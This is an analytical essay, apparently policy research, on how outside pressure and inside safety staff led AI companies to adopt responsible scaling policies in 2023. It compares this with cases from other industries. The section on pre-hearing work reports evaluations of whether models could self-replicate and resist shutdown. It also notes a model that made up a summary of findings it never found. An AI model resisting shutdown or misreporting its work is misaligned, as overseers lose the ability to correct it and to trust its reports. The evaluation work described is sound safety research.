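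Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, offered xAI as a counterexample. The press had covered its Grok model identifying itself with Hitler and producing antisemitic messages, yet the company still seemed able to hire. Karnofsky replied that some companies would always do less than others, and that even xAI had published a safety policy. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that bad press influences people only if they already care about the subject. Researchers who don't care may join a criticised company for the pay or the computing power.

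At least one prominent researcher has made the kind of move Karnofsky describes. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a company's safety record might increasingly affect recruitment. But one senior researcher's move is weak evidence of a trend, especially since he specialised in safety.

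The threat to resign is also most useful before anyone carries it out. In the model, staff can impose a cost of 4 partly because they might leave. Once they have left, the company has already absorbed that cost and has fewer advocates for the next dispute. Brookings adds that others will replace them, and that company leaders still control the budgets for training new models. The best evidence for this channel would be recruiters reporting that candidates ask about safety commitments, or managers discussing a policy as a way to keep particular people.

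Public attention might also lead companies without safety staff to hire some. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that such policies have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously. He thought outside pressure might push a company with sceptical leaders to hire such people, provided the pressure depended on what the company did in practice and not only on the wording of its policy.

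Part of the advocates' strength may be a result of public attention. Suppose a company hired its first safety team in the summer of 2023 to calm its critics, and the team then wrote a scaling policy. People who think outside pressure alone explains such policies could fairly cite this one as evidence, even though the team had become indispensable by the time it was written. A fair test therefore has to measure the advocates' strength before public attention rose, not just before the policy appeared.

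### A deadline and a draft

Public attention can help safety staff even when leaders do not oppose their proposals. A chief executive who has to appear at a hearing or a summit needs to be able to say what the company is doing about catastrophic risk. Writing a policy from scratch would take months, so the executive may adopt a draft the safety team has already written.

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how the US government chooses which issues to act on, argued that people develop solutions long before anyone in power is looking for them, then wait for a problem or a political change that makes their solution useful. He called these opportunities "policy windows". They tend to close quickly, so advocates who start drafting when one opens are often too late. By the same logic, a window inside a company mainly helps staff who have already prepared a proposal, and the choice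 of draft may depend less on its merits than on who finished one in time.

Safety staff use smaller opportunities in the same way. Five of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed had found it helpful to attach fairness work to changes the company was already making. One had done so while a team was moving its product to new hardware.

For a scaling policy, the evidence would be a draft written before the executive's request and a short time between the request and adoption. Since the executive wanted a policy anyway, any leverage would be over how strict it was. For example, commercial colleagues who had opposed a promise to pause training might let it through because they had no time to write an alternative.

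### Public goals

Once a company has published a goal, its staff can point out that missing it would be embarrassing. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that this was one of the original purposes of scaling policies. A company that has said publicly which safeguards it needs should work harder to have them ready, and a safety team that needs help from a busy engineering department can appeal to a commitment everybody already knows about. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its protection against "jailbreaks", users' tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, stronger than it would otherwise have been.

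Public attention matters here because a broken promise embarrasses a company only if people notice it. Lazzaro reports that OpenAI had presented the superalignment team as vital but never gave it the promised resources. The company disbanded the effort less than a year after announcing it. Outsiders can't easily check how a company divides its resources, so a promise of resources puts less pressure on managers than a promise to publish a test result before each release.

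One person told Wang and colleagues that some executives avoid responsible-AI commitments because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to later. In the model, greater attention would then increase the cost of accepting a policy as well as the cost of refusing it. If a public promise raises the cost of accepting a policy from 10 to 13, the combined pressure of 12 is no longer enough. A company might respond by making the commitment vague, or by adopting it internally without publishing it. If engineers cite a published goal when they ask for resources, or spending rises as a deadline approaches, that would suggest public goals work. Frequent revisions just before deadlines would suggest that managers find it easier to change the goal than to meet it.

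### When attention works against safety staff

Bad press can also lead a company to say less. One person told Wang and colleagues that their company was working on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to discuss the work or make it visible in any way. Another worried that even a weak lawsuit could force the company to hand over potentially embarrassing internal documents. A cautious lawyer might dislike a scaling policy, for example, because it describes in writing how the company's product could contribute to thousands of deaths.

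Gladstone AI heard concerns that legal teams were already stopping researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in papers and other public statements. If that was common, rising attention in 2023 may have moved some decisions from safety staff to lawyers and press officers. The lawyers and press officers would then have had reason to prefer a general statement of principles over numerical thresholds, because a general statement is hard to break.

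Staff who speak to outsiders may also risk their jobs or their influence. Rakova and colleagues found that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work. When they presented their early findings at a workshop, participants pointed out that outside groups can often press a company more freely than employees who fear repercussions. Employees know more about what the company is doing, so participants recommended coordinating internal and external pressure. But colleagues may see this as disloyal. If managers suspect a safety team of helping journalists, they could exclude it from the meetings where its arguments would have counted.

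Public attention can also reward companies for appearing safe. One person told Wang and colleagues that companies were competing to show they were responsible about advanced AI, but that nobody agreed on what was enough, so a company did not have to do much. In that situation, a press release may satisfy critics as well as a strict policy would, so the company has less to lose by refusing the policy.

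Money may be the largest force working against safety staff. Private funding for generative AI start-ups reached $25.2 billion in 2023, almost nine times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With more money and more competitors in the field, a company has more to lose by pausing. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that the excitement about generative AI had made more colleagues aware of its risks but had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse".

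Much of the money came because ChatGPT was useful and popular. Hearings and warnings about extinction may have added to the excitement by drawing attention to how powerful the technology could become, but nobody has measured that effect. Money can also help safety staff. Five people in the same study said their companies had more resources for such work when business was good, and three described hiring freezes or heavier workloads in worse times.

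The size of all these effects remains uncertain because researchers have relied mainly on what staff tell them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included controlled experiments. The review found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more professional, but employers' support was still uneven. Deng and colleagues nevertheless advise policymakers to take advantage of companies' tendency to build up their responsible-AI work in anticipation of regulation.

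## What have outside pressure and inside reformers done in other industries?

In 2023, the AI industry had few cases of strong outside pressure without strong inside reformers, or the reverse. Researchers have found better cases in hospitals, factories and drug companies, where they could sometimes observe the kinds of decisions that AI companies keep private.

### Two hospitals under the same rule

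From July 2003, American hospitals had to limit surgical residents (doctors training in surgery) to 80 hours of work a week. Residents had been working 100 to 120. *Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009) follows two teaching hospitals, given the pseudonyms Advent and Bayshore, for 15 months as they prepared for the rule.

Both hospitals set up night teams in July 2002 so that interns (first-year residents) could hand over their unfinished routine work in the evening and go home. But surgical custom forbade interns from giving paperwork to more senior residents, and many senior residents and staff surgeons resisted. They gossiped about interns who handed work over, and several surgeons admitted to spending less time teaching those interns. Some night residents accepted the work and then "forgot" to do it.

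Kellogg tracked 101 shift changes, watching 56 directly and getting detailed reports of the others. The table shows how often interns handed over routine work.

| | Before the night teams | Once practice had settled |
|---|---|---|
| Advent | 0% of 20 shift changes | 91% of 35 |
| Bayshore | 0% of 16 | 0% of 30 |

The change failed at Bayshore even though it had many supporters there. Among the more senior residents, 11 of 17 at Bayshore and 12 of 28 at Advent supported it in interviews before the night teams started. The directors of surgery supported it at both hospitals, partly because the hospitals could lose their accreditation for training residents.

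The difference was that Advent's reformers had somewhere to meet. Each team ended the day in a conference room or a quiet part of the ward, usually with everyone present, from the intern to the night resident. In months when a team had no opponents on it, its members used these meetings to solve practical problems, such as who would write up patients' notes after a busy night. Bayshore's teams met in a lounge where other residents were using the computers, and some members were usually missing. Its reformers complained to each other over lunch, but the people who had to coordinate the changes never all met together.

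Advent's reformers could eventually show the surgeons that handovers worked among willing colleagues. After ten and a half months, the surgeons agreed to replace the most resistant group of night residents with an intern. Bayshore's reformers suggested the same change, but the surgeons there refused and the reformers stopped trying.

If we treat Advent before the night teams as a case of reformers without outside pressure, the formula for interaction gives 91 − 0 − 0 + 0, so the combination accounts for the whole rise. Two hospitals can't justify a result that precise. The night teams also brought extra staff, without whom there was hardly anyone to take the interns' work, so the case in the first column lacked both outside pressure and enough staff. Kellogg also looked for an explanation only after seeing the results. Advent's more prestigious programme, for example, might have made its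 surgeons more open to change. Kellogg answers that Advent's reformers tried the new system in their meetings only on teams without opponents, whereas a generally open culture should have encouraged them on every team. The hospital had also assigned residents to teams at random, so the reformers had not arranged to work together.

Both hospitals had adopted the night teams, but whether the policy worked depended on the reformers' ability to organise. Bayshore's result was typical. Kellogg cites a national study which found that interns kept to the limit in only 33% of general surgery programmes in the first year. An AI company could likewise publish a scaling policy under outside pressure, only for its engineers to run the tests late or assume that someone else will act on the results.

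### Protection from lawsuits

American equal-opportunity law is a better guide to how insiders get a policy adopted. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not explain how to comply. When the government expanded enforcement in the early 1970s, executives wanted to know how to avoid lawsuits, but no single official could tell them.

*Inventing Equal Opportunity* (Dobbin, 2009) argues that personnel managers worked out how employers could guard against discrimination lawsuits. They recommended written job descriptions, open advertising of vacancies and formal performance evaluations, and later added grievance procedures for sexual harassment. They had wanted many of the earlier measures since the 1950s as part of a modern personnel system, and could now also present them as what Dobbin calls "plausible bureaucratic vaccines against litigation". Company lawyers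 might have taken over this work, but they were reluctant to recommend remedies that no court had approved.

This is close to the interaction account. The personnel managers already had designs, the law made executives receptive, and the managers cited the legal risk to argue for their designs. The first to act were personnel experts at military contractors such as Lockheed and General Electric, which could lose government business under an order President Kennedy had signed in 1961. Judges then looked to leading companies to define good practice. For example, 95% of employers already had anti-harassment procedures when the Supreme Court made two rulings in 1998 that people credit with spreading them.

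The personnel managers also benefited. They had less of their traditional work as unions declined, but equal-opportunity programmes gave them new duties. By the end of the century their profession had grown tenfold, while the workforce had doubled. Dobbin adds that nobody had evidence that these measures stopped discrimination, though judges gave companies credit for adopting them. So insiders can use outside pressure to win a real concession that does little for the people it was meant to help.

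Dobbin's history shows less about what the law would have achieved without the personnel managers. Some American companies did nothing, which he attributes to the lack of a strong central authority. French companies didn't build elaborate systems either, because they correctly expected their courts not to reinterpret the law. This suggests that experts are most useful to executives when the rules might change. But the French comparison varies the legal system and not the strength of personnel departments, so it can't separate their effects.

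Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* describes what happened after companies had hired specialists to run their affirmative action programmes. The Reagan administration eased the pressure on companies in the early 1980s by cutting back enforcement. With affirmative action under attack, personnel experts began to justify diversity training and family-friendly policies as ways to raise productivity. Insiders who won a policy by pointing to a threat may therefore be able to defend it on other grounds once the threat recedes. That would be harder with a promise to pause AI training, which has no obvious benefit for productivity.

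### An exaggerated threat

There is some evidence that personnel experts overstated the danger of lawsuits, as safety staff might overstate the danger of regulation. Starting in the 1970s and 1980s, for instance, American employers worried about "wrongful discharge" claims. Under one legal theory, a court could find that an employer had implicitly promised not to dismiss people without good cause, and employees could sue if the employer broke that promise.

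*Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) compared employers' risk from wrongful discharge lawsuits, estimated from published cases in six states, with accounts of that risk in personnel and law journals. The journals described a much greater threat than the cases supported. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because published cases leave out claims that companies quietly settled. The comparison also doesn't show whether the journal writers exaggerated on purpose, or how many employers changed their policies after reading them.

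Still, laws and court rulings may not capture all the effects of outside pressure. Executives respond to threats they believe are real, and they often learn about those threats from colleagues who want the company to act.

### Which department gets heard

Outside demands usually reach a company through particular departments. Lawyers deal with regulators and complaints from activists, while marketing staff hear from customers. In *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, Delmas and Toffel (2008) therefore predicted that factories facing similar pressure would respond differently depending on which department had more influence over their environmental decisions.

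In late 2003, a survey went to 3,160 American plants in heavily polluting industries. The 536 replies came mostly from managers who handled environmental matters. The questions covered two voluntary measures. One was ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that many large customers wanted their suppliers to adopt. The other was joining government environmental programmes.

Delmas and Toffel expected influential marketing departments to make managers more responsive to customers, and so more likely to adopt ISO 14001. They expected influential legal departments to make managers more responsive to regulators and activists, and so more likely to join government programmes. They also expected managers at plants with influential legal departments to avoid ISO 14001, because lawyers would worry about liability for violations its audits might uncover. Data from nearly 500 plants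 supported the predictions.

If the same is true of AI companies, a government request might produce different policies depending on whether the company passed it to lawyers, public relations staff or safety researchers. Lawyers who worry about audits might also worry about a policy that requires the company to record how dangerous its models are.

The survey is weaker evidence of interaction than it may seem, because an influential department and strong outside pressure could each make managers more responsive without either increasing the other's effect (the "each helps separately" pattern). Managers also reported both the pressure and the departments' influence themselves, at a single point in time, so a manager who had just joined a government programme might remember the lawyers as more influential because of it. Neither joining a programme nor adopting ISO 14001 guarantees cleaner factories.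 ISO 14001, for example, doesn't require any particular level of environmental performance beyond a commitment to obey the law.

### Protest with no allies inside

Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied how the German campaign against genetic engineering affected six drug companies between 1980 and 1990, using 18 interviews, 295 newspaper articles and company records. They found no executives or scientists who took up the campaigners' cause. The companies' public relations departments organised the counter-attack, shareholders rejected the activists' resolutions, and customers kept buying genetically engineered drugs from abroad. A federal law passed in 1990 permitted most of what the campaigners opposed.

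But several companies held back from biotechnology in Germany because the protests had weakened the people inside who wanted to pursue it. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, since teachers would criticise them. Executives who championed the technology risked looking embattled and distracted. Chemists whose expertise was losing value could now cite public concern about ethics, as could managers of chemical divisions when competing for money.

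Protest also made the investments look worse financially. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30%, while overspending on development by half cut it by only 10%. Boehringer Mannheim got approval to expand its plant in conservative Bavaria within a few months, while Hoechst, near Frankfurt, where the Green Party was strong, waited four years or more. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

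Weber and colleagues argue that a company's internal politics affected how much damage the protests did. Diversified companies had executives who had no stake in biotechnology and could put money into chemicals instead, whereas specialist drug companies saw biotechnology as essential to their future.

| Company | Local protest | Business | New biotechnology products in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
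| Hoechst | Strong | Diversified | Less successful |
| Bayer | Strong | Diversified | Less successful |
| BASF | Moderate | Diversified | Less successful |
| Schering | Strong | Diversified at first, more specialised from about 1990 | Successful |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Weak | Drugs | Successful |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Weak | Drugs | Successful |

At five of the six companies, it is hard to separate the effect of protest from that of internal politics, because the diversified companies also faced more protest. The exception is Schering, which was in Berlin, a centre of the movement, and mostly avoided commercial biotechnology in the late 1980s. New managers took over in 1989, sold several chemical businesses and bought two American biotechnology companies the next year. This is consistent with internal politics having mattered, but Schering also partly escaped the protesters by going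 abroad. It later had Boehringer Ingelheim manufacture one of its drugs in a more conservative state.

So public attention can change a company's decisions even if the company has no reformers to strengthen. At an AI company, the equivalent of the biotechnology champions would be a product manager pressing for an early release. Bad press might weaken that manager and make it look as if the safety team had won the argument. The chemists' example also gives anyone reading internal records a reason for caution, because colleagues with quite different aims may borrow the language of safety.

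The campaigners also wanted companies to give up genetic engineering, while a scaling policy lets a company continue if it has the right safeguards. Hoechst could satisfy its investors by making ceramics instead, but a company that sells only AI has no such alternative. Hostility to AI itself might therefore have little effect on that company, while a demand for a specific precaution could still succeed.

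### Pledges about eggs

Of these examples, campaigns for cage-free eggs come closest to the outside-only account. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky recalls that animal welfare groups funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. Ten protesters might be enough to persuade a company that a pledge was better than bad publicity. Once some companies agreed, others followed quickly.

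Karnofsky mentions no inside reformers. The campaigners had already worked out a standard that companies could afford, and he says the method worked only because such measures were cheap. This matches the case in the earlier model where a ready-made design lowers the cost enough for outside pressure to succeed alone. If scaling policies looked equally cheap in 2023, because their main costs would come later, companies might have published them with little internal argument.

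Keeping the promises was harder. Karnofsky estimated in 2025 that companies had kept "like 50%, maybe more" of them, and campaigners returned to protest at companies that had not. He co-founded the organisation that paid for the campaigns, so he is not a neutral judge of their success, though his estimate is modest. It suggests that outside pressure can get many promises quickly but has to continue if companies are to keep them. Anyone with access to a restaurant chain's purchasing records can check whether it has bought cage-free eggs, but it is much harder to check whether an AI company tried seriously to find dangerous abilities in its model.

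### How AI companies differ

These cases show that outside pressure can make inside reformers more effective, and that those reformers can determine whether a policy works. They cannot show that this happened at AI companies in 2023. Inside allies were not always necessary, since the German protests worked without them and the egg campaigns apparently did not need them either.

There are very few leading AI companies. Delmas and Toffel could compare hundreds of factories, so one unusual manager made little difference to the result. At an AI company, one chief executive's opinion might determine whether a policy exists. The companies also read each other's policies and hire each other's researchers, so when a second company adopts a policy, that is not independent evidence. The German drug industry was similarly concentrated, with six companies making up about 80% of its research-intensive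 part, and Weber and colleagues had the same difficulty separating causes.

AI researchers are also harder to replace than surgical interns. Bayshore's interns depended on hostile surgeons for their training and their next jobs, so they had good reason to give up. Leading AI researchers can move to a competitor, so even without outside pressure, a group of them might win a concession that the interns could not. But being hard to replace also gives more leverage to colleagues who want to release models faster.

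Some AI founders, most clearly Anthropic's, already shared the safety advocates' concerns. Directors at the hospitals Kellogg studied also supported reform, yet nothing changed at Bayshore. Those directors had little authority over surgeons' daily work. A founder who controls budgets and release dates can do much more, so Anthropic's founders may have needed less public attention to adopt a policy, though they would still have needed their staff to carry it out.

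The largest difference is that the disasters scaling policies address have not happened. Personnel managers could point to companies that had lost in court, and Advent's surgeons saw when somebody forgot to prepare a patient for an operation. German biotechnology is a closer match. Campaigners there warned of irreversible accidents if engineered bacteria escaped, and compared the danger to nuclear power, a comparison that became more persuasive after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Companies changed their plans largely because officials and courts could delay a factory while people argued about the risk. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic did not need a permit from the American government to release a model in 2023.

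## Who designed the scaling policies, and when?

Paul Christiano, the main author of the idea, was a former OpenAI researcher who worked for none of the AI companies at the time. He ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that ARC Evals then belonged to. In its September 2023 guide, METR credited him with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. A week earlier, Anthropic wrote in RSP 1.0 that its commitments were "in the spirit of" the framework Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Anthropic also mentioned emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

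### Work before the hearings

Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, was already describing the core idea behind scaling policies in early 2023. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at a conference in California, Barnes (2023) explained that her group wanted to know whether a model could copy itself to a new server, get money and resist attempts to shut it down. They tested text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's most capable public models, on small parts of this task. When they asked it to improve the program that controlled it, the model searched a file, found nothing, and made up a summary of its findings.

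Barnes hoped to use such tests as the basis for agreements requiring developers to apply suitable safeguards once a model passed a certain point. That is the basic rule of a scaling policy, and a model's ability to copy itself later became one of Anthropic's two level 3 thresholds.

To get companies to adopt the rule, she planned for ARC Evals to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, get "some friendly labs" to sign up, and then ask governments to make the standards mandatory. She expected people to welcome a finished text because it would save them the work of writing one.

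Barnes's slides listed several reasons why companies might agree. They do not want a catastrophe either, a promise that applies only if danger appears is a light burden, and other industries have standards. Employees, customers and the public might also give them incentives. She saw public pressure as one reason among several, and she thought companies had "untapped willingness" to accept standards. Her view was a forecast by someone who needed companies to cooperate, but it is closer to the inside-only account than to the other two.

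Karnofsky (2023) was also hopeful. On 23 February 2023, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would explore standards that companies would at first enforce on themselves. He reported "significant interest from some AI labs" but did not name them. He had been preparing to hand over his job for more than a year, since before ChatGPT's release, but those preparations were about who would run Open Philanthropy and do not show when he became interested in safety standards.

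One reader replied that companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed to look helpful and keep governments away, and pointed out that Karnofsky's wife owned shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Karnofsky answered that he might limit himself to advising, and that he expected a lot of advice on standards to come from AI company employees. The outside designers and the company insiders were therefore never entirely separate.

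The evidence that work began before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is weak. The EA Forum reading list *Standards and regulation* includes an essay that Karnofsky published three weeks after the release. Leftover slides at the end of Barnes's presentation describe the same test on an older model, text-davinci-002, and one mentions commitments not to release or scale a model once the risk passes a threshold. OpenAI had replaced that model by the end of November, so her group may have had the idea before ChatGPT. But the slides are undated, and researchers often keep using old models.

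The design was still far from finished in the spring of 2023. On an early version of its website, ARC Evals said it was exploring voluntary standards "preliminarily" and was not sure it would establish any. The page mentions an anonymous user who gave ChatGPT the goal of destroying humanity. This was probably the ChaosGPT experiment of April 2023, which would date the page to that month or later.

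Progress in the models may explain this timing better than public attention does. Barnes remarked that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself. By 2023 the best models could do some of the steps, so researchers could start writing tests and deciding what a pass should mean. The same progress made ChatGPT popular, so the design of the policies and the public attention could have appeared together without either causing the other.

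### Anthropic's promise and its drafts

Anthropic announced plans for something like a scaling policy six months before it adopted one. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the company said it planned to commit publicly to not developing models "beyond a certain capability threshold" unless it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. This was two weeks before the open letter calling for a pause and ten weeks before the Senate hearing. A year later, a reader asked in *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible commitments* whether the company had kept this promise, and another reader presumed that the RSP fulfilled it. That is likely, because the RSP's wording is close to that of the earlier plan.

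The public plan to adopt the rule is the best evidence for the inside-only account at Anthropic, because it shows what the company's leaders intended before most of the year's hearings, letters and summits. An early draft would show only who had written the content.

Anthropic named no threshold, no safeguard and no date beyond "the near future", and companies often drop plans this vague. Public attention had also begun to rise, and Anthropic said it was setting out its views then because more people had become aware of AI progress. But much of that awareness came from ChatGPT. Anthropic would probably still have made the March promise without the hearings, letters and worried coverage, but might have kept it later or less strictly.

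The detailed drafting seems to have started in the summer. Dario Amodei told the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, written several drafts from scratch and devised the system of safety levels (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). Another co-founder, whom he did not name, had spent half their time on it for three months, bringing the total to about two months of full-time work. Amodei credited ARC with first suggesting such policies.

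If the three months ended when Anthropic published the policy, they began around the middle of June, after the Senate hearing and the statement on extinction. This timing fits the interaction account, which predicts that a general plan will become a serious draft once attention has risen. But Anthropic may have been waiting for ARC Evals, whose ideas were still preliminary that spring. Nobody has described a draft that commercial colleagues blocked before June, so the timing is weak evidence that the attention helped.

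Other staff also took part in the drafting. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) disclosed that he had been involved as a research scientist at Anthropic. One reader wanted a company's senior safety staff to write and sign its policy, not just be involved, so that outsiders would know the people who understood the risks best endorsed the final text. Anthropic's chief executive wrote much of its policy, which gave it authority inside the company but leaves outsiders less sure whether the company's safety researchers thought it strict enough.

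### What governments contributed

The government proposals that Anthropic mentioned are easiest to find in the less demanding part of its policy. At level 2, which covered the models it already had, Anthropic promised measures such as publishing descriptions of its models, keeping a channel for reporting flaws and training models to refuse harmful requests. It said these overlapped substantially with the commitments companies had made to the White House in July. The White House's published summary doesn't include the policy's more demanding parts, which were the pause in training and the expert attacks that a level 3 model must withstand before release.

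When a government proposal resembles a scaling policy, the government may have got the idea from the same people as the companies did. METR noted in its guide that the companies had promised the White House they would test whether models could replicate themselves, and Barnes's group had been working on that test for months. METR also wrote that it had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling, and it referred readers to Anthropic, Michelle Donelan and a California state senator, who had all discussed the idea in public.

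British officials' reported praise came too late to influence the first version of the RSP. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told senators that Anthropic, where he was a co-founder and chief science officer, had been encouraged by feedback from senior British officials, who wanted other developers to propose similar policies. But the news report he cited is dated 25 September, six days after Anthropic published the RSP. Officials could have told Anthropic privately during the summer that governments would welcome the policy, but Kaplan did not mention any such conversation.

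This evidence counts strongly against the idea that hearings and summits determined what the policies contained. But that idea is only part of the outside-only account. Supporters of the account can reply that executives under enough pressure would have found a design somewhere, and the designers made one easier to find by publishing theirs for anyone to use.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced its policy before finishing it. In late October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a new team under Aleksander Mądry to deal with catastrophic risks. In an update for the British summit, OpenAI promised a Preparedness Framework and said it was still setting up the team. The update already listed cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, nearly the same four areas as in the framework OpenAI published seven weeks later.

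So somebody at OpenAI had chosen the main categories by October, but it isn't clear who, or who first proposed a framework. Staff may have argued for the framework and the new team for months before the company announced either, so the public order of events can be misleading. OpenAI promised a policy at a government's request and then finished it with a new team, which looks as if executives responded directly to outside pressure. On 6 December, Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told senators that the Preparedness team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk, which identifies who was in charge by then but not who had asked for the work.

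ARC Evals plausibly influenced OpenAI's framework, but this is hard to prove. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that the framework has a similar structure to ARC Evals' outline, and that ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's staff therefore knew the group before it published the outline. But by December they could also have copied the structure from Anthropic, and any policy that ties safeguards to test results will look roughly like this. OpenAI also made some choices of its own, such as treating persuasion as a catastrophic danger.

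Much less is known about how Google DeepMind wrote its framework. By May 2024 its staff could read both Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's, and some of them had known the designers for years. For example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg wrote a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences with Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others. Ideas could easily have passed between these people in private, so it is difficult to treat the three companies' policies as independent inventions. These connections don't show who at Google DeepMind wanted a framework, or whether anyone there opposed it.

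### How reliable are later memories?

Karnofsky gave the fullest account of the designers' aims in February 2026. He recalled that he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, and that he had three goals:

- to make companies work urgently on safeguards by giving them public goals to meet;
- to try out measures that governments could later require, which would serve as a minimum for regulation if politicians wanted it, and might be the best available if they did not;
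- to build agreement about which abilities are dangerous and whether models have them.

He added that a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal. Documents from 2023 support his account of the second goal well, since Barnes had described almost the same plan, but they only partly support his memory of the pause. In its guide, METR suggested an exception for a company that had told governments its scaling was no longer safe but thought its competitors' scaling was worse. But METR also asked companies to be ready to pause, and suggested that a policy might require an indefinite pause for a model that could cause human extinction. Hubinger presented the policies as a better kind of pause.

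Karnofsky said he was reporting his own thinking, not METR's, so there may be no contradiction. But when he wrote this, he was defending a revision of Anthropic's policy that weakened its promise to pause. Someone in that position might honestly remember the pause as less important than it had seemed to colleagues at the time.

In 2025, Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies had "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. His account leaves out the summits and government requests that the other companies were also responding to, which makes Anthropic's example look more influential.

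He was more accurate about an earlier event. He told the same audience that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure about safety and did not want to start a race. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That account supports his claim of a delay and part of the motive he gave, but it does not confirm the exact length.

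Documents from the time can have the same problem. METR's guide describes scaling policies as a first step for safety-concerned companies to take themselves, not as something designed for policymakers. That description may well be accurate, but METR wrote it in October 2023, a month after publishing the guide, because readers worried that the original paragraph presented the policies as a substitute for regulation.

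### Whom did Anthropic's founders have to persuade?

Amodei wrote drafts of the policy and was chief executive of the company that adopted it, so he needed no leverage over its leader. At OpenAI, Mądry led the team responsible for the framework, but the chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions under it and the board would be kept informed, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). A safety team in that position might well need outside pressure to get its way.

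Anthropic's founders had already accepted a commercial cost by delaying Claude in 2022, when few people were watching. Amodei thought the cost was real, since Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success. This is some evidence that strong advocates could achieve a lot without public attention. But a young company can give up possible customers more easily than a company that may have to disappoint existing customers and investors. A single delay also leaves the founders free to decide differently next time, whereas a scaling policy is meant to limit that freedom.

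The same founders controlled Anthropic throughout 2021 and 2022 but did not publish a scaling policy. This supports the interaction account if what they lacked was public attention. But they also lacked a worked-out design and models capable enough to make the tests interesting, and either could explain the delay.

Several groups could still have resisted in 2023. Investors would bear much of the cost of a pause. The policy also affected the companies that distribute Claude to their own customers. Anthropic said it would check that its contracts with these partners were compatible with the safety levels, and the contracts had to require the partners to follow the same or similar safety measures. During a pause, the partners would keep the models they had but have to wait for better ones.

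Public attention could have helped in such negotiations. A large partner that rejected safety terms in the autumn of 2023 would have risked an embarrassing story, and an investor might have seen the policy as protection against stricter laws. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* mention no objections from either group, but Amodei was encouraging other companies and governments to copy the policy, so he had little reason to discuss any doubts his investors had. An email showing that a partner rejected the terms and then accepted them because of the summit would be good evidence of leverage at Anthropic.

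Amodei seems to have relied on his own authority with employees. He told the summit that the founders' work on the policy had been a meaningful signal to staff of how seriously they took safety. He advised other companies to build the rules into their product plans and make clear that a missed safety deadline could delay both training and releases. Anthropic's security, misuse and testing teams had to hire much faster to be ready for level 3. A product manager who objected would have been arguing with the chief executive, and press coverage would have made little difference to the outcome.

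The founders may also have wanted to restrain themselves. Promising to pause disrupted little in 2023, but they could expect the decision to pause to be much harder in a year or two, when they had more customers and a competitor close behind. By making the promise while governments and journalists were watching, they made it more embarrassing to break. This was leverage over their own future decisions only in a loose sense, because nobody in 2023 had refused anything. The promise also didn't fully bind them, because the board could still change the policy.

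## Did hearings and summits set the dates of the policies?

The British request for safety policies offers the best chance to see how a summit affected the timing. Officials asked for something very close to a scaling policy, and the companies had to answer by a known date. The request led to the publications of 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit.

### What Britain asked for

Michelle Donelan asked the companies about nine areas of safety. Many of the companies had already made promises to the White House in July on six of them, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide that officials released alongside the companies' answers. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which officials listed first.

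Under that heading, officials recommended all the main parts of a scaling policy, including preparations to pause. They even suggested that companies warn customers about possibly losing some access. But companies did not have to do any of this. Officials called the guide a "potential menu" and said companies were best placed to decide what applied to them.

The request was also mild, since a company with no policy could comply by describing its plans. Amazon's response, *AI Safety Summit*, appears to reproduce the wording. Donelan asked for "any draft or enacted policy documents" on how the company managed increasingly capable models, including when it would consider it unsafe to continue.

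### Did the request come before Anthropic's policy?

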